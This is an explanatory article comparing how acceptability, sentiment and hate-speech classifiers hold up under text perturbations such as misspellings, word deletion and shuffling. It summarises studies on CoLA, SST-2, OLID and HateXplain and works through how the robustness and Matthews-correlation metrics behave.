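# Why robustness to text perturbation differs between grammatical acceptability, sentiment and hate-speech classifiers

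## The tasks, the models and the perturbation test

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, or offensive or inoffensive. Many current classifiers are language models trained first on a large body of ordinary text and then on labelled examples of one task. A classifier's robustness is the degree to which it keeps its performance when the input changes in controlled ways, such as missing letters, dropped words or disrupted word order. Researchers call these changes perturbations, and they measure robustness by scoring the same classifier on a test set and on a perturbed copy of it. Classifiers that judge whether a sentence is grammatical lose most of their score under changes that barely affect classifiers of sentiment or offensive language, even when all of them started as the same language model.

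### From language model to classifier

*BERT* (2018), which introduced one of the most widely used language models, describes two training steps. In pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled text, partly by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) using labelled examples. Each task starts with its own copy of the pre-trained model, so fine-tuning BERT for grammar and for sentiment produces two different models. Fine-tuning hardly changes the architecture. It usually adds only a small output layer for the task, according to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), an overview of the field. In a BERT classifier, that layer turns the vector computed for a special marker at the start of the text into one score per label.

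BERT is an encoder, so its representation of a word can draw on context from both sides, whereas a decoder such as GPT-2 draws only on context from the left. Some models, such as T5, combine an encoder with a decoder. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared all three designs on the same tasks under the same perturbations, and much of what follows relies on its measurements. Here, "fine-tuned classifier" means any of these models after further training on a classification task.

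### Three tasks, four datasets

Acceptability is a native speaker's judgment of whether a sentence sounds right, which requires no training in grammar. "The children have eaten the bread" is acceptable and "The children has eaten the bread" is not. The standard dataset is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). It contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, labeled with the judgments the linguists printed next to them. Linguists write such examples to isolate one construction, so the unacceptable sentences in CoLA tend to look very much like acceptable ones and to have a single identifiable fault. The labels are open to dispute. When Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics doctoral students judge 200 of the sentences, the students' majority judgment contradicted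 the published label on 13% of them.

Sentiment classification is the task of predicting whether a writer liked what they are describing. For example, "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch" would count as positive. The data come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They used a parser to divide the sentences into 215,154 phrases and had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 is the version with only two classes. Most researchers got it through *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of English language-understanding tasks that also includes CoLA.

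Wang and colleagues write that GLUE uses only sentence-level labels for SST-2, but they list 67,000 training examples, several times the number of sentences in the treebank. Most of the examples must therefore be phrases cut out of sentences. This means that SST-2 classifiers train on fragments, unlike CoLA classifiers. Warstadt and colleagues expanded the few fragments they found in CoLA into whole sentences.

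Offensive-language detection is the task closest to a commercial use. As Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, platforms want to find abusive posts so they can delete them or pass them to a human moderator. The paper's dataset, OLID, consists of 14,100 tweets. Two crowd workers labelled each tweet, and a third labelled it if they disagreed. OLID's "offensive" category includes insults, threats and swearing aimed at nobody, so "This bloody train is late again" could qualify along with "Shut up, you clueless idiot".

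Hate speech is narrower than offensive language. Zampieri and colleagues sort the offensive tweets by target and note that insults and threats against a group correspond to what people commonly understand as hate speech. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), which describes a later competition that used the same scheme, lists ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religious belief among the traits that define such a group. "People from that country are vermin" is hate speech, while "you clueless idiot" is only offensive. Only about a quarter of the offensive tweets in OLID's training data (1,074 of 4,400) target a group. A classifier fine-tuned to detect offensive tweets in OLID is therefore mostly not a hate-speech classifier, and results for one may not apply to the other.

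The second dataset, HateXplain, separates hateful posts from offensive ones. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gathered 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, and had three Mechanical Turk workers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They wanted the distinction because some words used as slurs are also everyday vocabulary within a community or in song lyrics. The distinction is hard to draw. The three workers chose three different labels for 919 posts, which the researchers set aside, and agreement on the whole collection was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The workers also marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label, on average between five and six per post. Posts in the dataset average about 23 words.

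| Dataset | Source of the labels | Training examples | Class balance | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | The linguists who published the sentences | 8,551 | About 70% acceptable | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Three crowd workers per phrase | About 67,000 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
| OLID | Two or three crowd workers per tweet | 13,240 | 33% offensive | Macro-F1 |
| HateXplain | Three crowd workers per post | About 15,400 | 31% hateful, 28% offensive, 41% normal | Accuracy, macro-F1, AUROC |

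Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 for a class combines precision, the share of texts given the label that belong to the class, with recall, the share of texts in the class that were given the label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With two classes, AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one.

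### What researchers do to the text

The mildest perturbations act on characters, for example by turning "The old ferry crosses the lake every morning" into "The old fery corsses the lake every morning". Moradi and Samwald (2021) used seven such methods in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, including inserting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key and changing capitalisation. The amount of perturbation varies between studies. Neerudu and colleagues replaced characters with a probability of 0.10. If that probability applies to each letter separately, a five-letter word stays unchanged only 59% of the time, and a sentence of ordinary length will almost always contain several errors, considerably more than a careless typist would make.

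Word deletion usually removes every word of one part of speech, after a program has tagged each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Without its nouns, the ferry sentence reads "The old crosses the every"; without its verb, it reads "The old ferry the lake every morning". Neerudu and colleagues also tried dropping just the first or the last word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, also did the reverse, keeping only the nouns and verbs.

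Shuffling keeps every word but changes the order, and the damage depends on the size of the pieces being shuffled. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cut a text into consecutive groups of words and shuffled the groups. With groups of one word, the example might become "lake the morning old crosses every ferry the". With groups of three, it might become "crosses the lake every morning the old ferry", which is odd but still close to English. The amount of damage can therefore differ considerably between two studies that both report shuffling words.

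Adding text is a milder perturbation. Neerudu and colleagues appended irrelevant words equal to 10% of the input's length, which for a short sentence is a single word at the end.

The remaining families are meant to keep the sentence fluent. Word substitution replaces words with synonyms ("The aged ferry crosses the lake each morning") or, in the test that Neerudu and colleagues call "bias", switches the gender of words. Paraphrase restructures the sentence ("Every morning, the old ferry crosses the lake"). *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared the two on large language models and found that changes of wording lowered scores across nearly all models and benchmarks, and that the models were more sensitive to wording than to syntax. It tested general-purpose models on question-answering and similar benchmarks, not fine-tuned classifiers, so the result is at most a hint about the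 three tasks here.

Cruder perturbation methods can produce text that isn't fluent. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who worked with BERT classifiers for CoLA, SST-2 and HateXplain in *LIME-LLM*, point out that deleting words from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie bad", which is unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier's predictions on it are unreliable. They instead had a language model fill the gaps with new words, under instructions either to keep the classifier's current label or to push it towards a different one. Moradi and Samwald also warn that someone has to check the perturbed examples against their labels, because some perturbations change the correct answer along with the text.

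All the methods above except gap-filling change the text without consulting the classifier. In an adversarial attack, the attacker uses the classifier to search many possible edits for one that makes it err. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the prediction flips only when one particular word is deleted. Deleting a single word at random then causes an error one time in ten, while an attacker who can try every deletion always succeeds. The first rate estimates performance on careless writing and the second on hostile writing. Moradi and Samwald chose random noise because adversarial examples are worst cases that seldom turn up in ordinary use, and because most methods for finding them need access to the model's internals. This justification is weaker for hate speech than for film reviews, since people who want to get abuse past a filter do search for spellings that work.

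### How the score works

Neerudu and colleagues define the robustness score from two measurements of the same metric, $m_{\text{clean}}$ on the original test set and $m_{\text{perturbed}}$ on the altered copy:

$$\text{robustness score} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{perturbed}}}{m_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{m_{\text{perturbed}}}{m_{\text{clean}}}$$

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% has a robustness score of 0.9. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. Some scores are slightly above 1 because the classifier happened to do better on the damaged text.

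The metric *m* is whatever the task normally uses. For SST-2 that is accuracy. For CoLA it is Matthews correlation, which needs a little more explanation. Imagine 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable, and a classifier with these results:

| | Classifier's answer: acceptable | Classifier's answer: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: acceptable | 63 | 7 |
| Correct answer: unacceptable | 12 | 18 |

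Its accuracy is 81%. That sounds respectable until one notices that answering "acceptable" every time would already give 70%. Matthews correlation takes away the credit for this. Multiply the two counts of correct answers, subtract the product of the two counts of errors, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

$$\frac{63 \times 18 - 12 \times 7}{\sqrt{70 \times 30 \times 75 \times 25}} = \frac{1050}{1984} \approx 0.53$$

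The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect classifier, −1 for one that is always wrong, and 0 on average for answers unrelated to the truth, even when the classes are unbalanced. For a classifier that always answers "acceptable", the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. Warstadt and colleagues chose this measure because accuracy and F1 favour classifiers that lean towards the majority class. When students rechecked CoLA, their majority verdict scored 0.71 against the published labels, so a classifier that scores 0.6 is only 0.11 below human performance. The robustness score is a ratio of Matthews correlations for CoLA and a ratio of accuracies for SST-2, and the two measures have different floors.

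### Two explanations

One explanation for the difference between tasks is that the acceptability classifiers are brittle because they have overfitted to surface cues, which correlate with the label in CoLA without determining it. Perhaps a certain verb appears mostly in starred examples, or a certain sentence frame mostly in good ones. Perturbing the text would then remove the cue and lower the score. Warstadt and colleagues had overfitting in mind when they divided the corpus. Besides a test set from the same 17 publications as the training data, they set apart sentences from six others, to detect classifiers that had adapted to particular authors and constructions as well as those that had memorised sentences.

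The other explanation is that the stable classifiers are stable because they use task-relevant features, the properties of a text that the task's definition makes relevant to the answer. If a reviewer calls a film dreadful, the word "dreadful" is good evidence of a negative opinion, and most random edits leave it in place.

These can both be true, or both false, though people often present them as rivals. A grammar classifier might perform much worse because it responds correctly to damaged grammar, and a sentiment or hate-speech classifier might remain stable because it depends on a surface cue that the perturbation left intact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis raise this last possibility using a different task, natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed all nouns, every system they tested that answered directly kept far more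 of its advantage over guessing on one dataset than on another designed to make models that rely on cues fail. They conclude that stability under perturbation cannot by itself establish understanding.

The reason a classifier is robust or fragile affects what someone deploying it should do. A company might use an acceptability classifier to filter machine-written sentences. If the classifier has overfitted, its score on clean text overstates its ability, and it will also make mistakes on well-typed sentences from unfamiliar sources. The company then needs different training data, and putting a spell-checker in front of the filter will not fix the problem. If a moderation team's hate-speech classifier is stable because it relies on task-relevant features, the team can expect it to cope with the misspelled and clipped posts that make up much of its work. If the stability comes from trigger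 words, the classifier has a problem that random perturbation is badly suited to reveal. Mathew and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers may mark harmless posts as toxic because they mention a frequently attacked group, and such a post still mentions the group after its word order is scrambled.

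## How large the gap between tasks is

Neerudu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 classifiers for the GLUE tasks on text perturbed in eight ways. They downloaded BERT classifiers that others had fine-tuned, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves. On clean text, BERT reached a Matthews correlation of 0.564 on CoLA and an accuracy of 93.5% on SST-2. The table gives BERT's robustness scores, the fraction of each clean score left after the perturbation.

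| Perturbation | BERT on CoLA | BERT on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop verbs | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Swap words | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Change characters | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Drop nouns | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Drop the last word | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Drop the first word | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Add irrelevant words | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Switch gender | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the eight rows, BERT keeps 39% of its CoLA score and 96% of its SST-2 score. Deleting the verbs lowers its Matthews correlation on CoLA to about 0.03, which means its answers are almost unrelated to the linguists' labels. The same deletion lowers its SST-2 accuracy from 93.5% to about 89%.

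Small edits also lower scores on CoLA. Removing the first word of each sentence cuts the classifier's score by about half, and removing the last word cuts it by two thirds. The second result may not be fairly comparable with sentiment, because SST-2 sentences have a space before the final full stop. A program that splits text at spaces would delete only the full stop from a film review but a real word from a CoLA sentence, which would explain the perfect 1.00 for sentiment. The high scores for switching gender are also weak evidence of robustness, since any sentence without a gendered word goes through unchanged.

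Changing characters is the only perturbation in the table that substantially reduces the sentiment classifier's accuracy. The robustness score of 0.84 corresponds to an accuracy of about 79%, so the error rate more than triples, from 6.5% to about 21%.

Neerudu and colleagues describe GPT-2 as the most robust of the three models on CoLA, and most of its ratios are higher. When the first word is removed, it keeps 0.75 of its clean score, against 0.54 for T5 and 0.48 for BERT. But GPT-2's clean score was only 0.417. Multiplying each ratio by the model's clean score gives much closer Matthews correlations of about 0.31 for GPT-2, 0.26 for T5 and 0.27 for BERT. When the last word is removed, GPT-2 and BERT both score about 0.19. On SST-2 the three models stay within 0.02 of one another under every perturbation. The choice of task therefore matters far more here than the choice of model.

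Most of the other GLUE tasks behave more like sentiment than like acceptability, because they fail under only one or two perturbations, while CoLA, the acceptability task, fails under nearly all of them. On STS-B, which involves rating how similar two sentences are, BERT drops to 0.56 when nouns are removed and 0.58 when characters are changed. On MRPC, which involves deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another, BERT keeps at least 0.93 under seven of the perturbations but falls to 0.43 when characters are changed, where GPT-2 keeps 0.97.

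### Removing whole classes of words

A year earlier, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) deleted words more systematically in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* For each of eight GLUE tasks, they removed one of eight word classes at a time (adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, determiners, nouns, numerals, pronouns or verbs) from the test data, the training data or both, which makes 192 combinations. They tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text. The table shows its results when nouns or verbs were removed, with Matthews correlation multiplied by 100 for CoLA and accuracy in per cent for SST-2.

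| Where the words are missing | CoLA, no nouns | CoLA, no verbs | SST-2, no nouns | SST-2, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.1 | 64.1 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Test data only | 17.8 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Training data only | 39.7 | 23.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 34.3 | 20.2 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

The test-only row covers part of the same ground as the later experiment, which a different team ran with a different model, and the two found about the same gap. When verbs are removed, dividing by the clean scores gives RoBERTa a robustness score of 0.07 on CoLA and 0.94 on SST-2, compared with 0.05 and 0.95 for BERT. When nouns are removed, RoBERTa scores somewhat higher than BERT on CoLA (0.28 against 0.18) and the same on SST-2.

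The bottom row helps to separate two reasons for the fall. A classifier trained only on whole sentences may do badly on verbless ones because they are unfamiliar, or because they lack the information it needs. When Talman and colleagues removed the unfamiliarity by training on verbless sentences, the CoLA score rose from 4.3 to 20.2, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost. The noun version recovered about a third. Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of the fall, but most of it remains after this training.

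In the training-only condition, the test sentences are intact and their labels are not in doubt, yet removing verbs from the training sentences lowers the CoLA score by 41 points and the SST-2 score by less than one. The gap therefore can't come entirely from testing classifiers on sentences that the experimenter has broken. Broken sentences still cause a problem in training, though. Reviews usually still have the right label after losing their verbs, but most CoLA training sentences are labelled "acceptable" and keep that label, so the classifier is trained to accept thousands of ungrammatical sentences.

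Talman and colleagues also report how many points each task loses when a word class is removed from both training and test data. SST-2 loses the most without adjectives, 7.1 points, which makes sense for film reviews. It loses only 0.6 points without pronouns and 0.9 without determiners (words such as "the" and "every"), whereas CoLA loses 21 and 10. Even removing numerals, which presumably appear in few of the sentences, lowers the CoLA score by 5.5 points. The two tasks are scored in different units, but the patterns across word classes can still be compared. Sentiment depends mostly on a few word classes, while acceptability scores fall whichever class is removed.

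CoLA is the only task in the set that is fragile to every type of perturbation tested, but other GLUE tasks are fragile to some. Removing nouns from the test data lowers the STS-B score by 34 points, while removing verbs lowers it by less than 5, presumably because sentences about different things can look alike without their nouns. On RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, removing nouns lowers accuracy from 70% to 54%, which is close to guessing.

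Talman and colleagues examined how RoBERTa gets the sentiment right when a review's nouns have been deleted. They checked the remaining words with NRCLex, a tool based on a list of words that people have marked as positive or negative. Of the 761 noun-free reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly, 383 still had the right sentiment according to the list. They conclude that the classifier can rely on lexical cues, which here are single words that remain in the review and are positive or negative in themselves.

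Their follow-up fits that conclusion less well. With nouns and adjectives both removed, RoBERTa still classified 672 reviews correctly, about 77% of the test set, but the word list found the right sentiment in only 125 of those. Either the list misses many words that carry an opinion, or RoBERTa uses something besides obvious opinion words, or both. RoBERTa may also fill in the gaps, since it was pre-trained to guess hidden words. Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC and found that RoBERTa could recover a missing noun 34% of the time in an otherwise whole sentence, and 15% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs the figures were 66% and 31%. That accuracy is enough to help a little, but they did not run the test on film reviews.

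### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the words in a sentence removes only their order, while deleting words removes several kinds of information at once, so shuffling tests more directly how much each task depends on grammar. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words within sentences from six GLUE tasks with two possible answers, plus STS-B. They tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, and averaged the results over the three models and ten random shuffles.

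Their design gets round the awkward fact that CoLA and SST-2 normally use different metrics. For each classifier they kept only the examples it had answered correctly in their original order, then discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal. Every classifier therefore starts at 100% accuracy, and guessing gives 50% on every task. If accuracy after shuffling is $p$ per cent, the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that has disappeared is

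$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - 50}$$

A value of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1 means that the classifier might as well toss a coin.

| Change to the sentence | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single words | 50.7% | 84.0% |
| Shuffle groups of two words | 54.0% | 88.4% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 56.4% | 90.6% |
| Swap two nouns | 71.8% | 97.8% |

Shuffling single words gives an $s$ of 0.99 for CoLA and 0.32 for SST-2. This gap is still large, and it can't be an effect of comparing a Matthews correlation with an accuracy. The SST-2 result means that the classifier loses about a third of its advantage over random guessing, so it does depend on word order. Sentiment classifiers looked more robust when Neerudu and colleagues swapped words, with BERT scoring 0.98. The results differ partly because a full shuffle moves almost every word, and partly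 because the robustness score counts the half of the answers that a classifier would get right by guessing.

QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question, is more stable than SST-2 and keeps 89.4% accuracy after a full shuffle of the question. RTE is the most fragile task after CoLA and still keeps 75.7%. The five two-answer tasks other than CoLA lie between 75% and 90%, and CoLA is far below all of them.

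The acceptability classifiers label shuffled sentences unacceptable, whatever the original label was. Half of the test sentences were originally labelled "acceptable", so accuracy is 50%. The classifiers' average confidence was 0.93 on the original sentences and 0.95 on the shuffled ones. Pham and colleagues consider "unacceptable" the right answer for shuffled sentences, and it is hard to disagree, even though the score counts half of these answers as mistakes.

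Swapping two nouns is a subtler test, which Pham and colleagues describe as keeping the syntax correct while often changing the meaning. It had little effect on the classifiers for most tasks, but the CoLA classifier lost more than half of its advantage. Swapping nouns can easily make a sentence ungrammatical, though. "The dogs near the gate are barking" becomes "The gate near the dogs are barking", where the verb no longer agrees with its subject. The drop would be strong evidence of brittleness if the swapped sentences were grammatical, but without a person checking each one, we can't tell how many of the extra rejections were the classifier's mistakes.

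Pham and colleagues then used LIME to estimate how much each word mattered to the RoBERTa classifiers. LIME hides different words of an input and records how the classifier's confidence changes. Shuffling changed the average importance of a word by only 0.008 on four of the six tasks, including SST-2, but lowered it by 0.036 on CoLA. For sentiment, a word such as "thrilling" apparently contributes about as much in shuffled text as in a sentence, and the polarity of one prominent word agrees with the label of the whole review at least 60% of the time. The CoLA figure deserves less weight because the researchers drew their examples from those the classifier still got right after five shuffles, and for CoLA these must be almost entirely sentences that were unacceptable to begin with.

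Accuracy rises steadily in the table as the shuffled groups get longer. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) worked out why in *Local Structure Matters Most* by reordering GLUE inputs in about 50 ways, moving whole words, fragments of words or single characters. For each way, they measured how far characters had moved from their original position and how many pairs of neighbouring characters were still together. A four-word example with all its words shuffled scored 0.92 out of 1 on the second measure, because the words themselves were intact. Flipping neighbouring letters in the same sentence moved them very little but lowered the score to 0.32.

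The second measure predicted the loss of performance much better for every model Clouâtre and colleagues tried and for each GLUE task separately. This fits the results from BERT, where misspelling was the only perturbation that hurt the sentiment classifier. Heavy misspelling can destroy a word like "dreadful", which shuffling leaves intact. The finding doesn't shrink the gap between tasks, however, because it rests on rank correlations. These show that scores on both CoLA and SST-2 fall as local damage increases, but not how steeply each score falls.

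### Training without word order

The studies described so far shuffled words only at test time. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled them in the training data instead. They pre-trained several versions of RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia, including one on ordinary text, one on sentences with shuffled words, and one on ordinary text but without positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position in the sentence. Without these, the model could only treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary labelled examples and tested it on ordinary sentences.

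The version without positional embeddings gives the cleanest comparison between the tasks. It reached 83.2% accuracy on SST-2, against 93.8% for the normal model, and a Matthews correlation of 0.02 on CoLA, where the normal model averaged 0.52. The experiment didn't alter the labelled sentences, so the CoLA labels were as valid as before. Without information about word order, a model can still classify film reviews fairly well, but it can't judge acceptability at all. Even a model trained from random parameters, with no pre-training, got 82% on SST-2.

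The result for the model pre-trained on shuffled text is more surprising, because the model could still use word positions and could have learned how during fine-tuning. It scored 90.4% on SST-2 and 0.31 on CoLA. CoLA results for models of this kind vary too much between runs for a single score to show that pre-training on shuffled text caused a large loss. The normal model averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.21, and a version pre-trained on text shuffled in groups of two words averaged 0.51. On SST-2, the standard deviations for these models are all below one percentage point.

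In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the labelled examples used for fine-tuning but kept the test sentences in their normal order. Models could still exceed 80% on SST-2. CoLA, RTE and PAWS were among the tasks that depended most on training examples with normal word order. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset whose builders swapped words to make sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. Talman and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they removed words from the training data.

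In that experiment, when both models were fine-tuned on shuffled CoLA sentences, the one pre-trained on shuffled text did better on normal sentences than the one pre-trained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model pre-trained on normal text represents ordered and shuffled sentences so differently that what it learns from one doesn't transfer to the other, while the model pre-trained on shuffled text never learned to distinguish them. If so, learning word order can make a model's scores more fragile when its training and test data don't match.

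### Putting the words back in order

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) used a search procedure to test how much of its performance a classifier could recover from a sentence's unordered words by first working out their most plausible order. The search has no access to the original sentence. It starts from a random arrangement of the words, cuts it in three to five places, rearranges the pieces and uses GPT-2 to compute how probable each new version is as English. If the best candidate is more probable than the current arrangement, it becomes the new starting point. The search stops after 128 steps without improvement.

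Whitammer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task in the usual way, with 32 random seeds per task, which makes their averages more dependable than most CoLA results. When the test words were randomly shuffled, the CoLA score fell from 0.582 to 0.004 and SST-2 accuracy fell from 91.9% to 80.7%. With the order rebuilt, CoLA recovered to 0.392 (67% of its original score) and SST-2 to 86.0% (94% of its original score). On the entailment and paraphrase tasks, accuracy on the rebuilt sentences was at least 95% of the original. The researchers conclude that the original order carries very little information for most of these tasks, because a language model can usually guess it. The classifiers still need words in a sensible order, which is why random shuffling lowers their scores.

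CoLA is the exception, though one can overstate the difference. The search recovered 67% of the lost score on CoLA and only 47% on SST-2, but CoLA had lost much more. CoLA also has a problem that no other task has, because the search looks for the most natural sentence the words allow. A good search would turn an unacceptable sentence such as "Which did you buy book?" into "Which book did you buy?". The classifier would then correctly call the new sentence acceptable, but this would be scored as an error. Whitammer and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that many CoLA sentences have no grammatical order to find. So the score of 0.392 probably understates what the classifier could do with the rebuilt sentences, and the bag of words may give it more information about acceptability than the collapse to 0.004 suggests.

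### Where hate speech would fall

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by present standards. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reran the deletions and shuffles with current models in November 2026, CoLA was the most affected GLUE task and SST-2 still kept most of its performance. Acceptability classifiers therefore do seem to be more affected than sentiment classifiers, but the exact size of the gap depends on the perturbation and on how the loss is measured. With all the words shuffled, the acceptability classifiers lose essentially everything, while the sentiment classifiers lose 12% of their accuracy in Whitammer and colleagues' test and 32% of their advantage over guessing in Pham and colleagues' test.

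This ranking does not yet include hate speech. All of these teams worked mainly or entirely with GLUE, which has no hate-speech or offensive-language task. No published study appears to have tested acceptability, sentiment and hate-speech classifiers on the same perturbations. Researchers have tested hate-speech classifiers on noisy text, but in separate experiments with their own models and noise levels.

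Comparing scores from separate experiments is risky because the experiments differ in how much noise they add and how they handle labels. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) covers a wider range of tasks than the GLUE studies, including translation, reading comprehension and named-entity recognition, and reports that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. A hate-speech classifier that keeps 95% of its score with one typo per post may therefore be no more robust than a sentiment classifier that keeps 84% with a typo in every other word. As for labels, Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the deletions, negations and synonym replacements and remove those that changed the meaning, whereas the acceptability scores above come from perturbed sentences scored against their original labels.

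A direct comparison would not be difficult to run. It would require fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on CoLA, SST-2, OLID and HateXplain, applying the same perturbations at the same strength, and having people check a sample of the altered texts. Until then, the claim that hate-speech classifiers are as stable as sentiment classifiers, or more stable than acceptability classifiers, rests on separate experiments that were not designed to be compared.

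## How perturbations change the correct answer and how metrics widen the gap

Robustness scores compare a classifier's answers on damaged text with the labels people gave the original text. This comparison is fair only if the damage doesn't change the correct answer, and with film reviews it usually doesn't. Talman and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "An unclassifiably awful study". Without its nouns, the whole review reads "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is still clearly negative. They concede that such fragments are not ideal but don't consider them much of a problem for sentiment analysis.

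Damage to a sentence matters a great deal in acceptability classification because it can change the correct label. For example, removing the verbs from "The children have eaten the bread" leaves "The children the bread", which is not a sentence. A classifier that answers "unacceptable" is right, but a researcher who has kept the original label will mark it wrong.

The same edit can therefore change the correct answer in one task but not in another. Moradi and Samwald changed "What does a barometer measure?" to "What do a barometer measure?" and expected the correct answer to stay the same, provided that the task doesn't depend on subject-verb agreement. None of their five tasks depends on it. On film reviews, this kind of edit lowered BERT's accuracy only from 92.2% to 88.2%. In CoLA, it would make an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

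Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to compare perturbed texts with the originals. After misspellings and other mild edits, participants judged that 94% of the texts were understandable and had kept their meaning. After word deletions, synonym swaps, negation and changes in word order, they judged that only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, while 12% made sense but needed a new label and 49% no longer meant anything. These figures pool several tasks, and adding a "not" is supposed to change the meaning, so the share of film reviews that kept their label could be much higher. Still, the results suggest that sentiment labels may not always survive perturbation.

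### What a perfect judge would score

Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, about the proportion in CoLA, and a perturbation makes all 70 unacceptable while repairing none of the other 30. A perfect judge of grammar would call all 100 unacceptable. Scored against the original labels, that judge would have an accuracy of 30% and a Matthews correlation of 0 (by the convention for classifiers that always give the same answer), and so a robustness score of 0. A program that always answers "acceptable" would get 70% accuracy on the same perturbed sentences.

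Most perturbations ruin only some of the sentences. If a share $q$ of the acceptable ones become unacceptable and the unacceptable ones stay that way, the perfect judge's score against the original labels is

$$\text{Matthews correlation} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3\,(1-q)}{0.3+0.7\,q}}$$

| Share of acceptable sentences ruined | Perfect judge's accuracy | Perfect judge's Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
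| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 37% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.00 |

Since a perfect judge scores 1 on clean text, the last column is also the judge's robustness score. Some of these numbers match those that Neerudu and colleagues measured for BERT on CoLA. BERT scored 0.48 when they removed the first word of each sentence, 0.18 when they removed the nouns and 0.05 when they removed the verbs. A perfect judge would get the same scores if these deletions made 50%, 90% and 99% of the acceptable sentences unacceptable, respectively. These shares are believable. Deleting verbs would affect more sentences than deleting nouns, because almost every English sentence has a verb but some, such as "They left early", have no nouns.

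BERT makes mistakes even on clean sentences, so we can't infer from its robustness scores how many sentences were ruined. But the calculation does mean that a classifier with a very low robustness score on CoLA could be an excellent judge of acceptability or could be brittle.

Some of the high scores are also suspect. GPT-2 kept 0.24 of its CoLA score without verbs, against BERT's 0.05, and Neerudu and colleagues count this kind of result in GPT-2's favour. But if nearly all verbless sentences are unacceptable, a model that judged them correctly would keep almost none of its score, and GPT-2 probably kept more because it accepted more of them. BERT kept 0.85 when the researchers appended irrelevant words, although a stray word at the end makes most sentences unacceptable ("The old ferry crosses the lake every morning cupboard"). Either BERT missed many of the added words or few were added.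 The additions were set at 10% of the input's length, which is less than one word for a seven-word sentence, so a program that rounds down would have added nothing.

### Rejecting shuffled text

Shuffling raises the same problem, and researchers disagree about the correct answer for a shuffled text. Pham and colleagues argue that an ideal reader would refuse to classify one. In most of their tasks, one of the two labels can serve as a refusal, such as "unacceptable" in CoLA or "not duplicate" for a pair of questions. SST-2 has no such label, so they would expect an ideal reader to do no better than guessing on shuffled reviews. By this standard, the acceptability classifiers behaved almost perfectly, with 50.7% accuracy after a full shuffle, while the sentiment classifiers' 84% accuracy counts as a failure.

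That seems too strict for many reviews. One of their examples is "the film 's performances are thrilling", which a shuffle turned into "the film thrilling performances are 's". A person can still see that the writer liked the film. The standard is more reasonable for a review such as "good, not bad", because a shuffle can turn it into "bad, not good".

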